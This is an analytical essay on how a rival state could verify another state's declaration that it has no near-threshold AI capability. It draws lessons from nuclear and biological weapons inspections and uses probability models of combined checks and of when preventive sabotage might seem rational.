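Better evidence might not have prevented the Iraq war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into a security school, which thinks the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which thinks it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. Proof of disarmament could have changed the decision only if the security school is right. Before the war, some Americans also worried that inspectors would find little, and a Washington Institute paper warned that a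 focus on inspections could let Saddam outlast the world's political will. Inspection does little for a state whose rival would see a clean result as a trick or an inconvenience, so the state should try to get the rival to say beforehand which result would satisfy it.

### South Africa, 1991–1993

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and the uranium core of a seventh before its government stopped the program in November 1989. It took the bombs apart, melted down the uranium and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. It did not yet admit that it had ever had them, and the treaty did not require it to. Waldo Stumpf, who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, later said the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

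South Africa had to declare all its nuclear material, and the IAEA sent a team to check that the declaration was complete. The team relied mainly on a balance of uranium-235, the form of uranium needed for a bomb.

Uranium-235 fed into the plant = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the leftover uranium + losses

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. An enrichment plant concentrates this in a small amount of product and leaves behind a large amount of depleted uranium. Uranium-235 does not vanish during enrichment, so if a plant accounts for less of it than went in, the difference could be hidden bomb material or a measurement error. For example, if a plant has 100 tonnes of depleted uranium and its operators misjudge the share of uranium-235 in it by 0.03 percentage points, their total will be wrong by 30 kilograms. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly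 enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb.

The team did find a gap. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) suggests that careless accounting might explain it, because the plant's managers had measured the enriched uranium properly but had no formal program for the depleted uranium, which they considered almost worthless. The inspectors therefore compared the declared production with the plant's other records, including those showing which sections had been running and how much electricity the plant had used since 1980. These records agreed with one another and with the declaration. Many went back to the mid-1970s, although South Africa had to keep them for only five years. After another year of work on thousands of documents, the team had reduced the gap to what ordinary uncertainty could explain.

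The same investigation missed weapons facilities that held no nuclear material. Acting on a tip, the team visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, where South African officials said that a building was a store and workshop. The team took samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing, and South Africa had in fact never tested a bomb there. But the government had dug two deep shafts at the site for such tests, and the 1992 report does not mention them. The report also says that the IAEA had no information suggesting undeclared facilities. But the factory that had built most of the bombs stood close to the nuclear complex the team was inspecting. The factory had already returned all its enriched uranium.

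President F. W. de Klerk revealed South Africa's bombs on 24 March 1993. His government had destroyed most of the program's classified documents by the previous day. This could have repeated Iraq's mistake, but much evidence survived. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), inspectors traced the enriched uranium from the Atomic Energy Corporation to the bomb makers and back. They compared each bomb's logbooks with the lists of dismantled parts and checked the identification numbers on the parts that remained. They could not account for the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments, because nobody had recorded it.

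South Africa's government let inspectors into every facility they asked to see, including some it had not listed. It also gave them a standing invitation to return to any place connected with the old weapons program, and they could ask to see other places case by case. Inspectors watched workers fill the test shafts with sand and concrete. In an article on the investigation, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos stress how much effort and South African cooperation it took to get into closed plants and old archives.

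The IAEA found no sign that any sensitive part of the program remained, and other governments largely accepted this. South Africa's claim was easier to check than Iraq's because inspectors could still weigh the uranium from its dismantled bombs. Its motive was also easier to believe, since the government had already ended the program and wanted to end the country's isolation, and nobody was preparing to invade. Pabian, in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*, calls de Klerk's announcement a welcome sign of transparency, although it admitted that the country had concealed six bombs. Iraq's confession in 1995, by contrast, made other governments more suspicious.

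### The IAEA's broader conclusion

Before 1991, the IAEA mostly checked the material that states declared. Iraq had exploited this by running part of its secret nuclear program at a site that inspectors regularly visited. In response, the IAEA wrote the Model Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. The protocol gives the agency extra legal authority to detect hidden activities (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). States that accept it report much more, including information about uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs that reveal microscopic particles of uranium. The IAEA also studies satellite images and trade data, and assesses the state's nuclear program as a whole.

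Each year the IAEA decides what it can conclude about each state. Its *Drawing safeguards conclusions* explains that a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol can receive the strongest finding, known as the broader conclusion, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". To reach it, the IAEA must have completed all its evaluations and found no indication that the state had diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or carried out undeclared nuclear activity. If the IAEA is still evaluating whether undeclared activity exists, it concludes only that "declared nuclear material" remained in peaceful activities.

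The broader conclusion is therefore an official finding that a state's declaration is complete, which the earlier sections treated as the hardest thing to establish. The IAEA draws this conclusion when it has done what it considers a sufficient search and found no indication of a violation. It doesn't estimate the chance that it missed one, so a suspicious government has to judge for itself how likely the search was to find a violation.

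In June 2026, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) put the number of states with the broader conclusion at 75, with evaluations continuing for another 63. That was up from 69 at the end of 2019, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. Japan received its first broader conclusion about four years after its Additional Protocol took effect. The United Arab Emirates, which received its fourth in a row for 2025 according to Rasheed's *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, waited about twelve years for its first, and Morocco waited about thirteen. South Africa first received it around 2010, nearly two decades after it declared its material. State A's AI declaration expires after three months, so a worried rival cannot wait that long.

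A state can lose the IAEA's broader conclusion through no fault of its own. According to the EU statement, the IAEA could not draw it for Ukraine because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some material. The 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran a practical reason to cooperate, because some restrictions would have ended early if the IAEA had reached the broader conclusion.

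Iran never obtained the IAEA's assurance that its nuclear program was exclusively peaceful. In June 2025, Grossi said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the agency could not provide it. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites within days, and the United States joined in later that month. A year later, the European Union said the IAEA still could not verify Iran's previously declared highly enriched uranium, and blamed Iran's lack of cooperation. Attacking nuclear sites can therefore leave the attacker knowing less than before about the material it feared.

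### Clearing a single site

In the late 1990s, the United States suspected that North Korea was building a secret reactor or plutonium plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* explains that satellites had photographed tunnels and pipelines there, and that the same crew had built the Yongbyon nuclear complex. North Korea had promised in the 1994 Agreed Framework to freeze its plutonium program, and it denied that the new site was nuclear.

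North Korea first asked for $300 million to let American inspectors in, but later accepted food aid instead. NTI reports that the country received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million, after the inspection. Such a payment can get inspectors into a site, but it also gives a poor state a reason to dig another suspicious tunnel in the hope of being paid again.

Fourteen Americans visited the North Korean site at Kumchang-ni in May 1999. Rubin (1999), in *Report on the US Visit to the Site at Kumchang-ni*, says they took an initial tour, then spent two days underground, following their own plan through the tunnels and measuring and filming everything. They found almost nothing but bare rock, and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. This was unusually good evidence because, although North Korea had months to remove equipment before the visit, it would have struggled to make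 a finished plant look like an unfinished tunnel.

The United States concluded that the site did not "at present" violate the agreement. According to the FAS copy of the findings, the tunnels were also unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for extracting plutonium from used fuel. The Americans could not rule out that North Korea had intended some other nuclear use, or that it could adapt the site later. A second team visited a year later, and Reeker (2000) reported in *Second Kumchang-Ni Site Visit Completed* that nothing had changed.

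The Americans believed what they saw at Kumchang-ri, but they learned little about the rest of the country. Suppose a government puts the chance of a secret program at 30%, and thinks that such a program would have a 40% chance of being at the inspected site. Even a perfect inspection of that site would have a 60% chance of missing a program somewhere in the country, so finding nothing lowers the government's estimate only to about 20%. North Korea later turned out to have been working on enriching uranium, which it could do elsewhere. In 2002 it abandoned the Agreed Framework, and it then resumed making plutonium. Hecker's *An Update on North Korean Nuclear Developments* describes how officials invited him to Yongbyon in January 2004 and, in that one visit, proved that they had plutonium by handing him a jar with a piece of it inside.

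Inspectors can check a site more systematically when both sides have agreed on the procedure. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, tried this on 8 March 2023 at a former air defence site near Menzingen in Switzerland. Podvig (2023) explains in *Verifying the Absence of Nuclear Weapons* that states might agree to store their warheads in central depots, far from missiles and bombers. Inspectors would then confirm that certain other storage sites held none.

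The Swiss Army worked with UNIDIR on the Menzingen Verification Experiment, which followed a model protocol. The first step was to freeze the site. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Partners with UNIDIR on Menzingen Verification Experiment* says that satellite images were used to confirm that nobody removed anything while the inspectors were travelling, and to check the site diagram's accuracy. On site, the inspectors selected objects for radiation measurements. *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe*, by Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, reports that neutron and gamma detectors were used to confirm that these objects were not nuclear.

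New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, let inspectors use neutron detectors to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear. Plutonium emits neutrons that pass through most containers, but highly enriched uranium emits few neutrons, and its gamma rays are easier to block. A low reading from a thick-walled container is therefore weaker evidence that it holds no weapon. Inspectors can ask the host to open such a container. If it holds no weapon, opening it reveals no weapon design, so absence is easier to check than the authenticity of a warhead.

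Menzingen meets the conditions for an exhaustive search because the site has a boundary, a warhead is bulky and radioactive, and satellites can watch the gates. The exercise there, however, lasted one day and had a friendly host, so it could test the procedure but not how often inspectors would miss a warhead that a determined army had hidden.

### The biological weapons visits

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but did not set up an inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian drug and vaccine business. Britain and the United States learned the program's scale in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

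A joint British and American team visited four Soviet institutes in January 1991. David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, wrote in 2002 that officials used false quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of some laboratories. At the Vector institute in Siberia, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts claimed the milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors left convinced that the biological weapons program was real, but the Soviet government kept denying it.

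President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons program in 1992. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on visits to one another's non-military biological sites, with unrestricted access, sampling and interviews. Most AI inspectors could not expect terms this good. British and American experts visited Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russians then visited sites in the United States and Britain.

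The visits settled very little. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and staff can sterilise it before visitors arrive. Research on dangerous germs is legal if its purpose is defensive, so inspectors had to judge intentions from equipment that looked the same whether the purpose was defensive or offensive. Accounting for the material did not help, because a gram of bacteria needs only 20 doublings to become a tonne. A state can destroy all but one vial of its stock and start again.

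The Russian visits to American sites ran into the same problem. One site was a Pfizer plant in Indiana, which the US Army had built during the Second World War to produce biological weapons and Pfizer had later used to make antibiotics. The Americans knew the plant no longer had a military purpose, but its history and large fermenters gave suspicious visitors plenty to ask about. Companies also worried about their trade secrets.

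An earlier exchange shows that a visit can convince the visitor without convincing his government. Ken Alibek, a senior official in Biopreparat, toured American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991. He later wrote that he came home certain that the United States had no offensive program, but that others wanted the delegation to report one.

The agreement provided for visits to military sites, which were the West's greatest concern, but the governments never agreed on the terms and the process lapsed in the mid-1990s. Three decades later, the US State Department still assesses that Russia has an offensive biological weapons program.

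### What carries over to AI

| What the verifier must account for | Closest precedent | What inspectors can reconcile | What escapes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Uranium, and Iraq's imported missiles | Factory and sales records against serial numbers | What the chips computed |
| Training runs | South Africa's enrichment plant | Logs, electricity use and saved copies of the model | Runs that nobody logged |
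| Algorithms | Know-how for growing germs | Very little, apart from research records | Ideas that a few people keep to themselves |
| Weights | A vial of bacteria | Copies that the prover declares | Any other copy |

Like uranium, chips do not multiply, so a verifier can count them. But inspectors could also use the uranium balance to work out what the South African plant had done, because making each kilogram of bomb material left depleted uranium behind. A chip that has trained a secret model is no different from one that has been idle. Electricity records are the nearest substitute for that evidence of past use, and they were useful in South Africa because inspectors could compare them with several other sets of records.

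A state that may one day have to prove it has no near-AGI capability should start keeping records now, including records of failed projects, scrapped chips and hardware it would prefer to keep secret. South Africa benefited from old papers that no rule had required it to keep. The state's first declaration should also include everything embarrassing, such as smuggled chips. If the rival learned of these a year later, it would wonder what else the state had left out, as the inspectors did in Iraq.

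If a state gives up a model that alarms its rival, deleting it in secret would be worse than Iraq's secret destruction of its weapons, because Iraq could at least dig up pieces of its bombs and a deleted file leaves no physical remains. The state should invite witnesses, record the file's hash beforehand and keep the training logs. Even then, the witnesses could confirm only that one copy was gone.

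Model weights and algorithms are closer to germs than to uranium because they are easy to copy and have ordinary commercial uses. A datacentre's purpose is as hard to judge from outside as a vaccine plant's. Verifiers do have one advantage with AI, since training a leading model still takes thousands of chips, while a secret laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria with modest equipment. This doesn't help them if the state has stolen a finished model.

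To protect its datacentres from attack, the prover's military may resist inspection much as Saddam's bodyguards did. South Africa could be open because it had ended its program and had little left to attack. A state that is behind in AI will probably still be trying to catch up, so inspectors will have to judge a program that changes while they study it.

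## Combining the evidence into one case

None of the checks described so far could support State A's declaration on its own. Before combining them, a verifier should write down which doubt each check addresses and what it would miss.

| Source of doubt | Check | What a clean result makes unlikely | What it leaves open | Is the tool ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden chips | Chip count, satellites, power records, inspections | A very large undeclared datacentre | Smaller or well-concealed sites, and chips within the count's margin of error | In use, but public counts are far too rough |
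| Secret work on declared chips | Logs, power meters, repeating parts of the training | A large unrecorded run in a known datacentre | The purpose of a recorded job | Logs and meters are ready, but repeating work between rivals is still a research problem |
| Unpublished algorithms | Research records, code review, interviews | Undeclared methods in the laboratories inspected | A small team somewhere else | Interviews are ready, confidential code review is not |
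| Untested or concealed abilities | Tests by the rival, with permission to train the model | Abilities that known methods can draw out | Better elicitation, and models that resist it | Testing is routine, but not between hostile states |
| A better model kept back | Matching declared models to training records | A missing model from a declared run | Stolen models and models trained on hidden chips | Partly |
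| A secret project of any kind | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | A large project with ordinary staff | A small, loyal or highly automated team | Ready, but nobody knows the miss rate |

The case is weakest on hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that the search for hidden chips will fail first as dangerous projects come to need less computing power. It estimates that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 needs cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 would fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure rests on one study of satellite images, in which a classifier found every datacentre above 10 megawatts and none of the few below it.

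Those estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. About 80,000 could perform 10^27 FLOP in a year, so a state could break State A's limit at a site the search might miss.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how a verifier could hash and time-stamp all the data entering and leaving a datacentre. The prover would later have to show that its declared jobs match that traffic. This would make secret work on declared chips much harder, but better monitoring of declared datacentres does not address undeclared chips.

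### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues have published a design for combining checks, in which the verifier must establish four things: that the prover's records of its declared computing are accurate, that the declared models pass the agreed tests, that the known datacentres did no unrecorded work, and that there are no hidden datacentres. If all four are true, the prover has complied.

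A cheating state needs to defeat only one of these parts and will choose the easiest. If the verifier would catch a violation 90% of the time in each of the first three parts but only 30% of the time in a hidden datacentre, its chance of catching a competent cheat is about 30%, and more work on the first three parts would not raise it.

A state could also cheat by combining small violations. For example, 40,000 hidden chips and unrecorded work equivalent to that of another 40,000 chips would together be enough for the run of 10^27 FLOP. To allow for this, Baker and his co-authors suggest setting the limit for each part at half the overall limit.

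One proposal has six layers, each a set of similar methods that covers all four parts. The first uses security features inside the AI chips to record what the chips run. The second uses network taps between chips, and the third uses power meters and other sensors together with repeated jobs. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to get past all six.

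The layers can also strengthen one another, because evading one may require the help of people who might talk. To defeat the security features in a chip, a state would need hardware specialists. One expert told Baker's team that the United States has only 100 to 200 researchers in hardware security, including graduate students. A state could hide a datacentre from satellites by building it underwater, but it might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of this.

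Baker and his co-authors call the six layers largely independent, but this seems overstated for hidden chips. A small team of loyal, closely watched people could defeat all three layers that depend on human sources. The technical layers mostly monitor chips that the verifier already knows about. They can cover other chips only if the chips or their servers block forbidden work, or if custody records go back to the factory, and most of today's chips have neither safeguard. A state hiding older chips might therefore face only two or three independent obstacles.

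Baker and his co-authors describe eleven remaining problems for the three technical layers. Engineers have to learn, for example, how to check that a finished chip matches its published design, how to tell from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job, and how much power that job should have used. Most were receiving little or no research in early 2025. The team knew of $4.1 million in relevant grants in 2024 and expected $2 million to $10 million more to be announced in 2025.

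Installation would cost far more. An accurate system might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean making and fitting millions of them. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and his co-authors recommend starting with pilot projects, then having leading security experts attack the system, and only then moving to mass production. They expect states could get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start much sooner. IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring computing power without the other side's help.

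### What several clean results are worth together

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* compares overlapping checks to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. Combining checks this way works only if they have different weaknesses.

Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that the prover has a near-threshold capability, and runs four checks. If the capability exists, the chip count misses it 50% of the time, the search for hidden sites 60%, informants 70% and tests of declared models 80%. If the checks are independent and never raise false alarms, the chance that all four miss the capability is the product of these four rates.

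0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.168

This joint miss probability is the likelihood ratio for four clean results, just as the miss probability was for a single inspection. Together, the four results lower the verifier's suspicion from 20% to about 4%.

Now suppose that in 40% of cases a single competent concealment effort defeats all four checks. The state might have bought chips through front companies before anyone began counting, put them on a military base with its own power station, and staffed the project with people who never leave. In the other 60% of cases the checks work as before.

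0.4 + 0.6 × 0.168 = 0.501

The same four clean results now leave a suspicion of 11%. The table shows how that figure changes if the verifier adds more checks or starts out more suspicious.

| Situation | Suspicion before | Joint miss probability | Suspicion after clean results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent checks | 20% | 17% | 4.0% |
| One effort defeats all four in 40% of cases | 20% | 50% | 11.1% |
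| The same, plus a fifth check that this effort also defeats | 20% | 45% | 10.1% |
| The same, plus any number of such checks | 20% | at least 40% | at least 9.1% |
| The same, plus one check that this effort cannot affect | 20% | 25% | 5.9% |
| Four independent checks, more suspicious rival | 50% | 17% | 14.4% |
| One effort defeats all four in 40% of cases, more suspicious rival | 50% | 50% | 33.4% |

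Independence between checks matters more than their number. The fifth check, which misses half the time, lowers the suspicion by one percentage point if the same concealment effort can defeat it and by five if that effort cannot affect it. Even an unlimited number of checks that the effort can defeat would lower the suspicion by less than five points.

The remaining suspicion rises from 4% to 11% partly because the shared weakness makes each check less reliable on its own, but mostly because the checks tend to fail together. If the four miss rates of 50% to 80% already included the shared weakness, the joint miss probability would be 41% and the remaining suspicion would still be about 9%.

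*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) studied the same problem in archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography. It found that even a surprisingly low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to achieve, and that a long run of unanimous evidence can reduce confidence because it starts to suggest that the process is faulty.

Something similar could happen with inspections. Suppose that one in five genuine inspections of an innocent state turns up a small discrepancy, such as a missing serial number, and that there is a 5% chance that the prover is staging all its inspections to look perfect. The chance that the inspections are staged rises to 14% after five spotless ones and to 82% after 20. A prover should therefore not tidy its records before the inspectors arrive.

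### The strongest combination

A limit on hidden chips is the best foundation for the case, provided it leaves a gap too large for better algorithms to plausibly close. The verifier can express this gap as a ratio.

Safety margin = chips the project would need with published methods / chips the prover could be hiding

A training run of 10^27 FLOP in a year needs about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose a country has 20,000 and the verifier's count is accurate to within 10%. The country could be hiding 2,000, so its safety margin is 80,000 divided by 2,000, or 40. A secret project would need methods 40 times as efficient as the published ones. That is well above the sixfold gain that Ho and his co-authors estimated for a year of progress, but below the highest catch-up estimate of 60.

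The country's 20,000 chips have a margin of only four, so the verifier would also have to check how the declared chips were being used. A country with just 1,000 chips would have a margin of 80 even if it secretly used them all. It could promise to stay below a fixed number of chips, and the verifier would only have to look for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on ownership needs no checks on use. A state with very few chips should offer such a cap, because it could then avoid exposing its software and research.

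China cannot rely on such a margin. A 3% error in the count of its chips would reduce the margin to about one, and even an error of 0.5% would leave it below six. The worldwide count is also incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that analysts have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that much of the remainder can be traced, but that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

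People who would know of a secret project are a good second source of evidence, because hiding the project from satellites and accountants tends to involve more people. Baker and his co-authors counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out builders, maintenance workers and suppliers, and a secret project would also need smugglers and guards.

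Two checks can catch more projects together than they would if they were independent, because hiding from one can expose a project to the other. If a search misses 60% of secret projects and informants independently miss 70%, then 42% escape both. If hiding from the search involves so many extra people that informants miss only half of the projects the search failed to find, the share that escapes both falls to 30%. The benefit will shrink if AI replaces most researchers, although a datacentre may still need people to build and maintain it.

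The third part of the combination is a set of tests that the rival runs itself, because results supplied by the prover would depend on the same government as the declaration. The tests cover only declared models, but they also help the rival judge the safety margin. If those models perform much better than their recorded computing power can explain, a hidden project might also need fewer chips than the rival assumed.

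This combination is weakest at ruling out a stolen model, because running one takes few chips and people, and the thief has no reason to submit it for testing. The company that lost the model may have the best evidence, so a verifier should ask its own country's laboratories about thefts before accepting the prover's claim.

### When the evidence disagrees

An honest prover's records mostly agree without special effort, because they describe the same events. A dishonest prover has to make its false account agree with records that other people keep for other purposes, such as electricity bills, a chipmaker's serial numbers and a university's staff lists. A serious contradiction is therefore more informative than another clean result.

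Suppose four independent checks have lowered a rival's suspicion to 4%, and it then compares a datacentre's logs with the power company's records. The comparison has a 30% chance of exposing a serious contradiction if the prover has a secret project, and a 3% chance if it does not. A match would lower the suspicion only to 2.9%, while a contradiction would raise it to about 30%.

A verifier should look for more comparisons of this kind. Baker and his co-authors suggest financial audits and simple plausibility checks. For example, if a major AI company claimed to have spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations, inspectors would have good reason to ask why.

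An innocent state can also have contradictory records, and each additional check is another chance to wrongly flag it. If four independent checks each have a 10% chance of flagging an innocent state, the chance that at least one does is 34%. The two governments should agree in advance on how to respond when a check flags something.

Baker and his co-authors propose that the verifier begin by asking for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent joint commission. It could then investigate the particular site or organisation more closely, a step that was enough to resolve South Africa's uranium gap. If closer investigation failed, it could ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its datacentres during the investigation.

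### Steps that cost something

A government can deny having a secret project whether or not it has one. Taking a step that would damage such a project is stronger evidence that it has none.

One example is joint custody of chips, in which guards from both countries control access to the datacentre. Suppose an innocent state would agree to this 60% of the time and a state with a secret project 10% of the time. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of one sixth and lowers a suspicion of 20% to 4%, as much as the four independent checks did. Custody also makes those chips unavailable for secret work, whatever the government's reason for agreeing.

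Handing over chips is much weaker evidence if the state can spare them. A government with 50,000 chips in a secret datacentre might gladly hand over 500,000 others. The verifier should ask for the chips that a secret project would most want, which are probably the newest ones in the largest clusters. It should also consider how easily the prover could reverse the handover. A government can end joint custody by expelling the foreign guards, although its rival would know at once. Destroying chips, or permanently altering them so that they cannot train models, is harder to reverse. The prover could also keep some of its best chips in a place where the rival could seize them if the agreement collapsed.

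Some useful steps place little burden on an honest government. Scher suggests that leaders publicly declare secret AI work a serious offence, even if a superior orders it, and encourage people to report it. He cites a 1973 order in which CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Like protecting whistleblowers, these measures would be risky for a government with a secret project.

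A prover could also accept surprise inspections anywhere in the country. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand such inspections, and the inspected state cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. The prover could also promise not to interfere with the rival's satellites and other national technical means, as the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, did in arms treaties from SALT I to New START.

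A state that fears sabotage takes a risk even in giving a rival an honest list of its datacentres, because the rival could use it to choose targets. Baker and his co-authors observe that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite this danger. But both could threaten nuclear retaliation. A state that mainly fears sabotage it cannot trace has less protection and may reasonably want something in return for the list.

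### How a combined case fails

Several reports may all depend on one source, especially if they repeat the same mistake or take their figures from the same office. If one ministry supplied a chip count, a power record and a training log, the three are not independent evidence, because the ministry could have falsified them to match. The verifier should find out who first recorded each fact. It can then remove each source in turn and see how much of the case is left.

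A prover may grant access only to sites it chooses. This is easy to recognise if the prover also sets the dates and the route. A less obvious sign is that the sites it refuses to open have something in common, such as the same military owner or an unusually large power supply. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a secret project exists, and an 80% chance that such a project would be at one of the refused sites. Perfect inspections of every other site, if they found nothing, would lower the 20% only to 17%. A long list of completed visits can conceal this, so the file should include every refusal and the reason given for it.

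Old evidence is another weakness, especially when the declaration is new. The verifier should check whether a renewed declaration reuses the previous one's attachments, or whether the prover presents evidence from different months as if it all described the same time. If inspectors visit one datacentre in January and another in March, the prover could hide chips by moving them to whichever site is not being inspected. Counting the chips at both sites on the same day, or sealing the first site until the second visit is over, would prevent this.

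The prover may also narrow its claim without drawing attention to the change. State A might say in January that it does not "possess" a system above the limit and in April that it has not "developed" one, which would no longer exclude a stolen model. It might drop the words about combinations of models and tools, or add a footnote that exempts research systems. A government that has just crossed the limit may prefer a narrower true statement to a lie, so a change in wording could be its rival's first warning. The verifier should compare each declaration with the previous one word by word and ask about every change.

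## How much remaining doubt a rival can accept

A verifier that has run every available check will still have some doubt, and its government has to decide whether to tolerate that doubt or attack. An attack makes sense only if the loss it would probably prevent is larger than the loss it would cause.

### When sabotage pays

Sabotage pays if p × q × L > S

A government gains by attacking when p × q × L > S. In this inequality, p is the chance that the near-threshold capability exists, and q is the chance that sabotage would stop it. L is the loss that stopping it would prevent, and S is the loss the attacker suffers by acting, including from any retaliation. The attacker suffers S even if the target turns out to have nothing. Dividing both sides by q × L gives the action threshold, S / (q × L), which is the value of p above which a government gains by attacking.

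Action threshold = S / (q × L)

The values of q, L and S in this section are illustrative. If S is 5, q is 0.5 and L is 100, the threshold is 10%. If the government expects a loss (L) of 1,000, perhaps because it fears for its independence, the threshold falls to 1%.

The four independent checks in the previous section left a doubt of about 4%. For the first government, an attack would prevent an expected loss of 2 (0.04 × 0.5 × 100) but cause a loss of 5, so it should hold back. For the second, an attack would prevent an expected loss of 20 and cause the same loss of 5, so attacking would reduce its expected loss even though there is a 96% chance that the target is innocent.

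| Rival's situation | S | q | L | Action threshold | Does a 4% doubt justify an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a serious loss | 5 | 0.5 | 100 | 10% | No |
| Fears for its independence | 5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1% | Yes |
| Has a cheap cyberattack that nobody could trace | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 2.5% | Yes |
| Fears for its independence, but expects heavy retaliation | 50 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 10% | No |
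| Fears for its independence, but doesn't know where the project is | 5 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 10% | No |

The last row is the most relevant after a thorough inspection, because most of the remaining doubt then concerns a hidden project. Saboteurs can't do much to a datacentre they can't find, which gives an innocent state some protection. But a frightened government could still attack something it can find, such as the power grid or the chip factories, hoping to slow every project at once.

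L depends on the rival as well as on the technology. A government that expects to copy or steal the new system within months has less to lose than one with no hope of catching up. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't otherwise compete. A state that has reassured its main rival may therefore still have to worry about a weaker one.

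Governments may also hold back even when their calculations favour an attack. Delaney estimates only a 60% chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by six months or more, even if it expected an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. He lists reasons for restraint from the wider debate, without endorsing all of them. For example, China would fear escalation, and physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI are far outside current norms, although cyberattacks are already normal.

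### Preventive attacks on states that have nothing

The formula treats p as fixed, but the prover's behaviour depends on how much doubt it thinks the rival will tolerate. Suppose a rival announced that it would accept any doubt below 10%. A state that knew its secret project would leave a doubt of only 4% could then go ahead safely.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) analyses this problem for military programs in general. In its model, if the rival can see every investment, the threat of preventive war deters a state from arming, and peace prevails. If investments can stay hidden, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence, so it will sometimes attack a state that was not arming.

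An innocent state becomes less safe as its rival gets better at sabotage, even if the rival's suspicion stays the same. If the effectiveness of sabotage, q, rises from 0.5 to 1, the action threshold halves, and the rival may attack over a doubt it used to tolerate.

*Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that models of this general kind predict too many wars because they assume that states know how power will shift, when in reality states have to estimate it. A government unsure what AGI would bring should use an average for L. If it sees a 10% chance of losing 1,000 and a 90% chance of losing 10, the average is 109, and its threshold is about 9%. Sceptics of AI superweapons could therefore make an attack less likely even if they only left leaders unsure that AGI would bring dominance.

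### Whether the doubt can become small enough

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers (August 2025) that rivals cannot observe each other's progress reliably enough for deterrence by sabotage to be stable. In his example of a false positive, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and start sabotaging its AI program, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. In his example of a false negative, American intelligence might miss a powerful new model design until China had superintelligence.

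In the formula, S is the loss from a false positive, which is an attack on an innocent state, and L is the loss from a false negative. A government for which L is 200 times S will accept many false positives to avoid one false negative.

Arnold gives several reasons to expect both errors. Chips and datacentres are poor guides to progress, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. The work is also spread over many laboratories. Spying on them can cause a crisis, since a spy sent to monitor progress can also steal the results. Arnold expects states to spread false information that understates their progress, which would be rational for any state that fears sabotage. A rival that expects this will also discount true claims of weakness.

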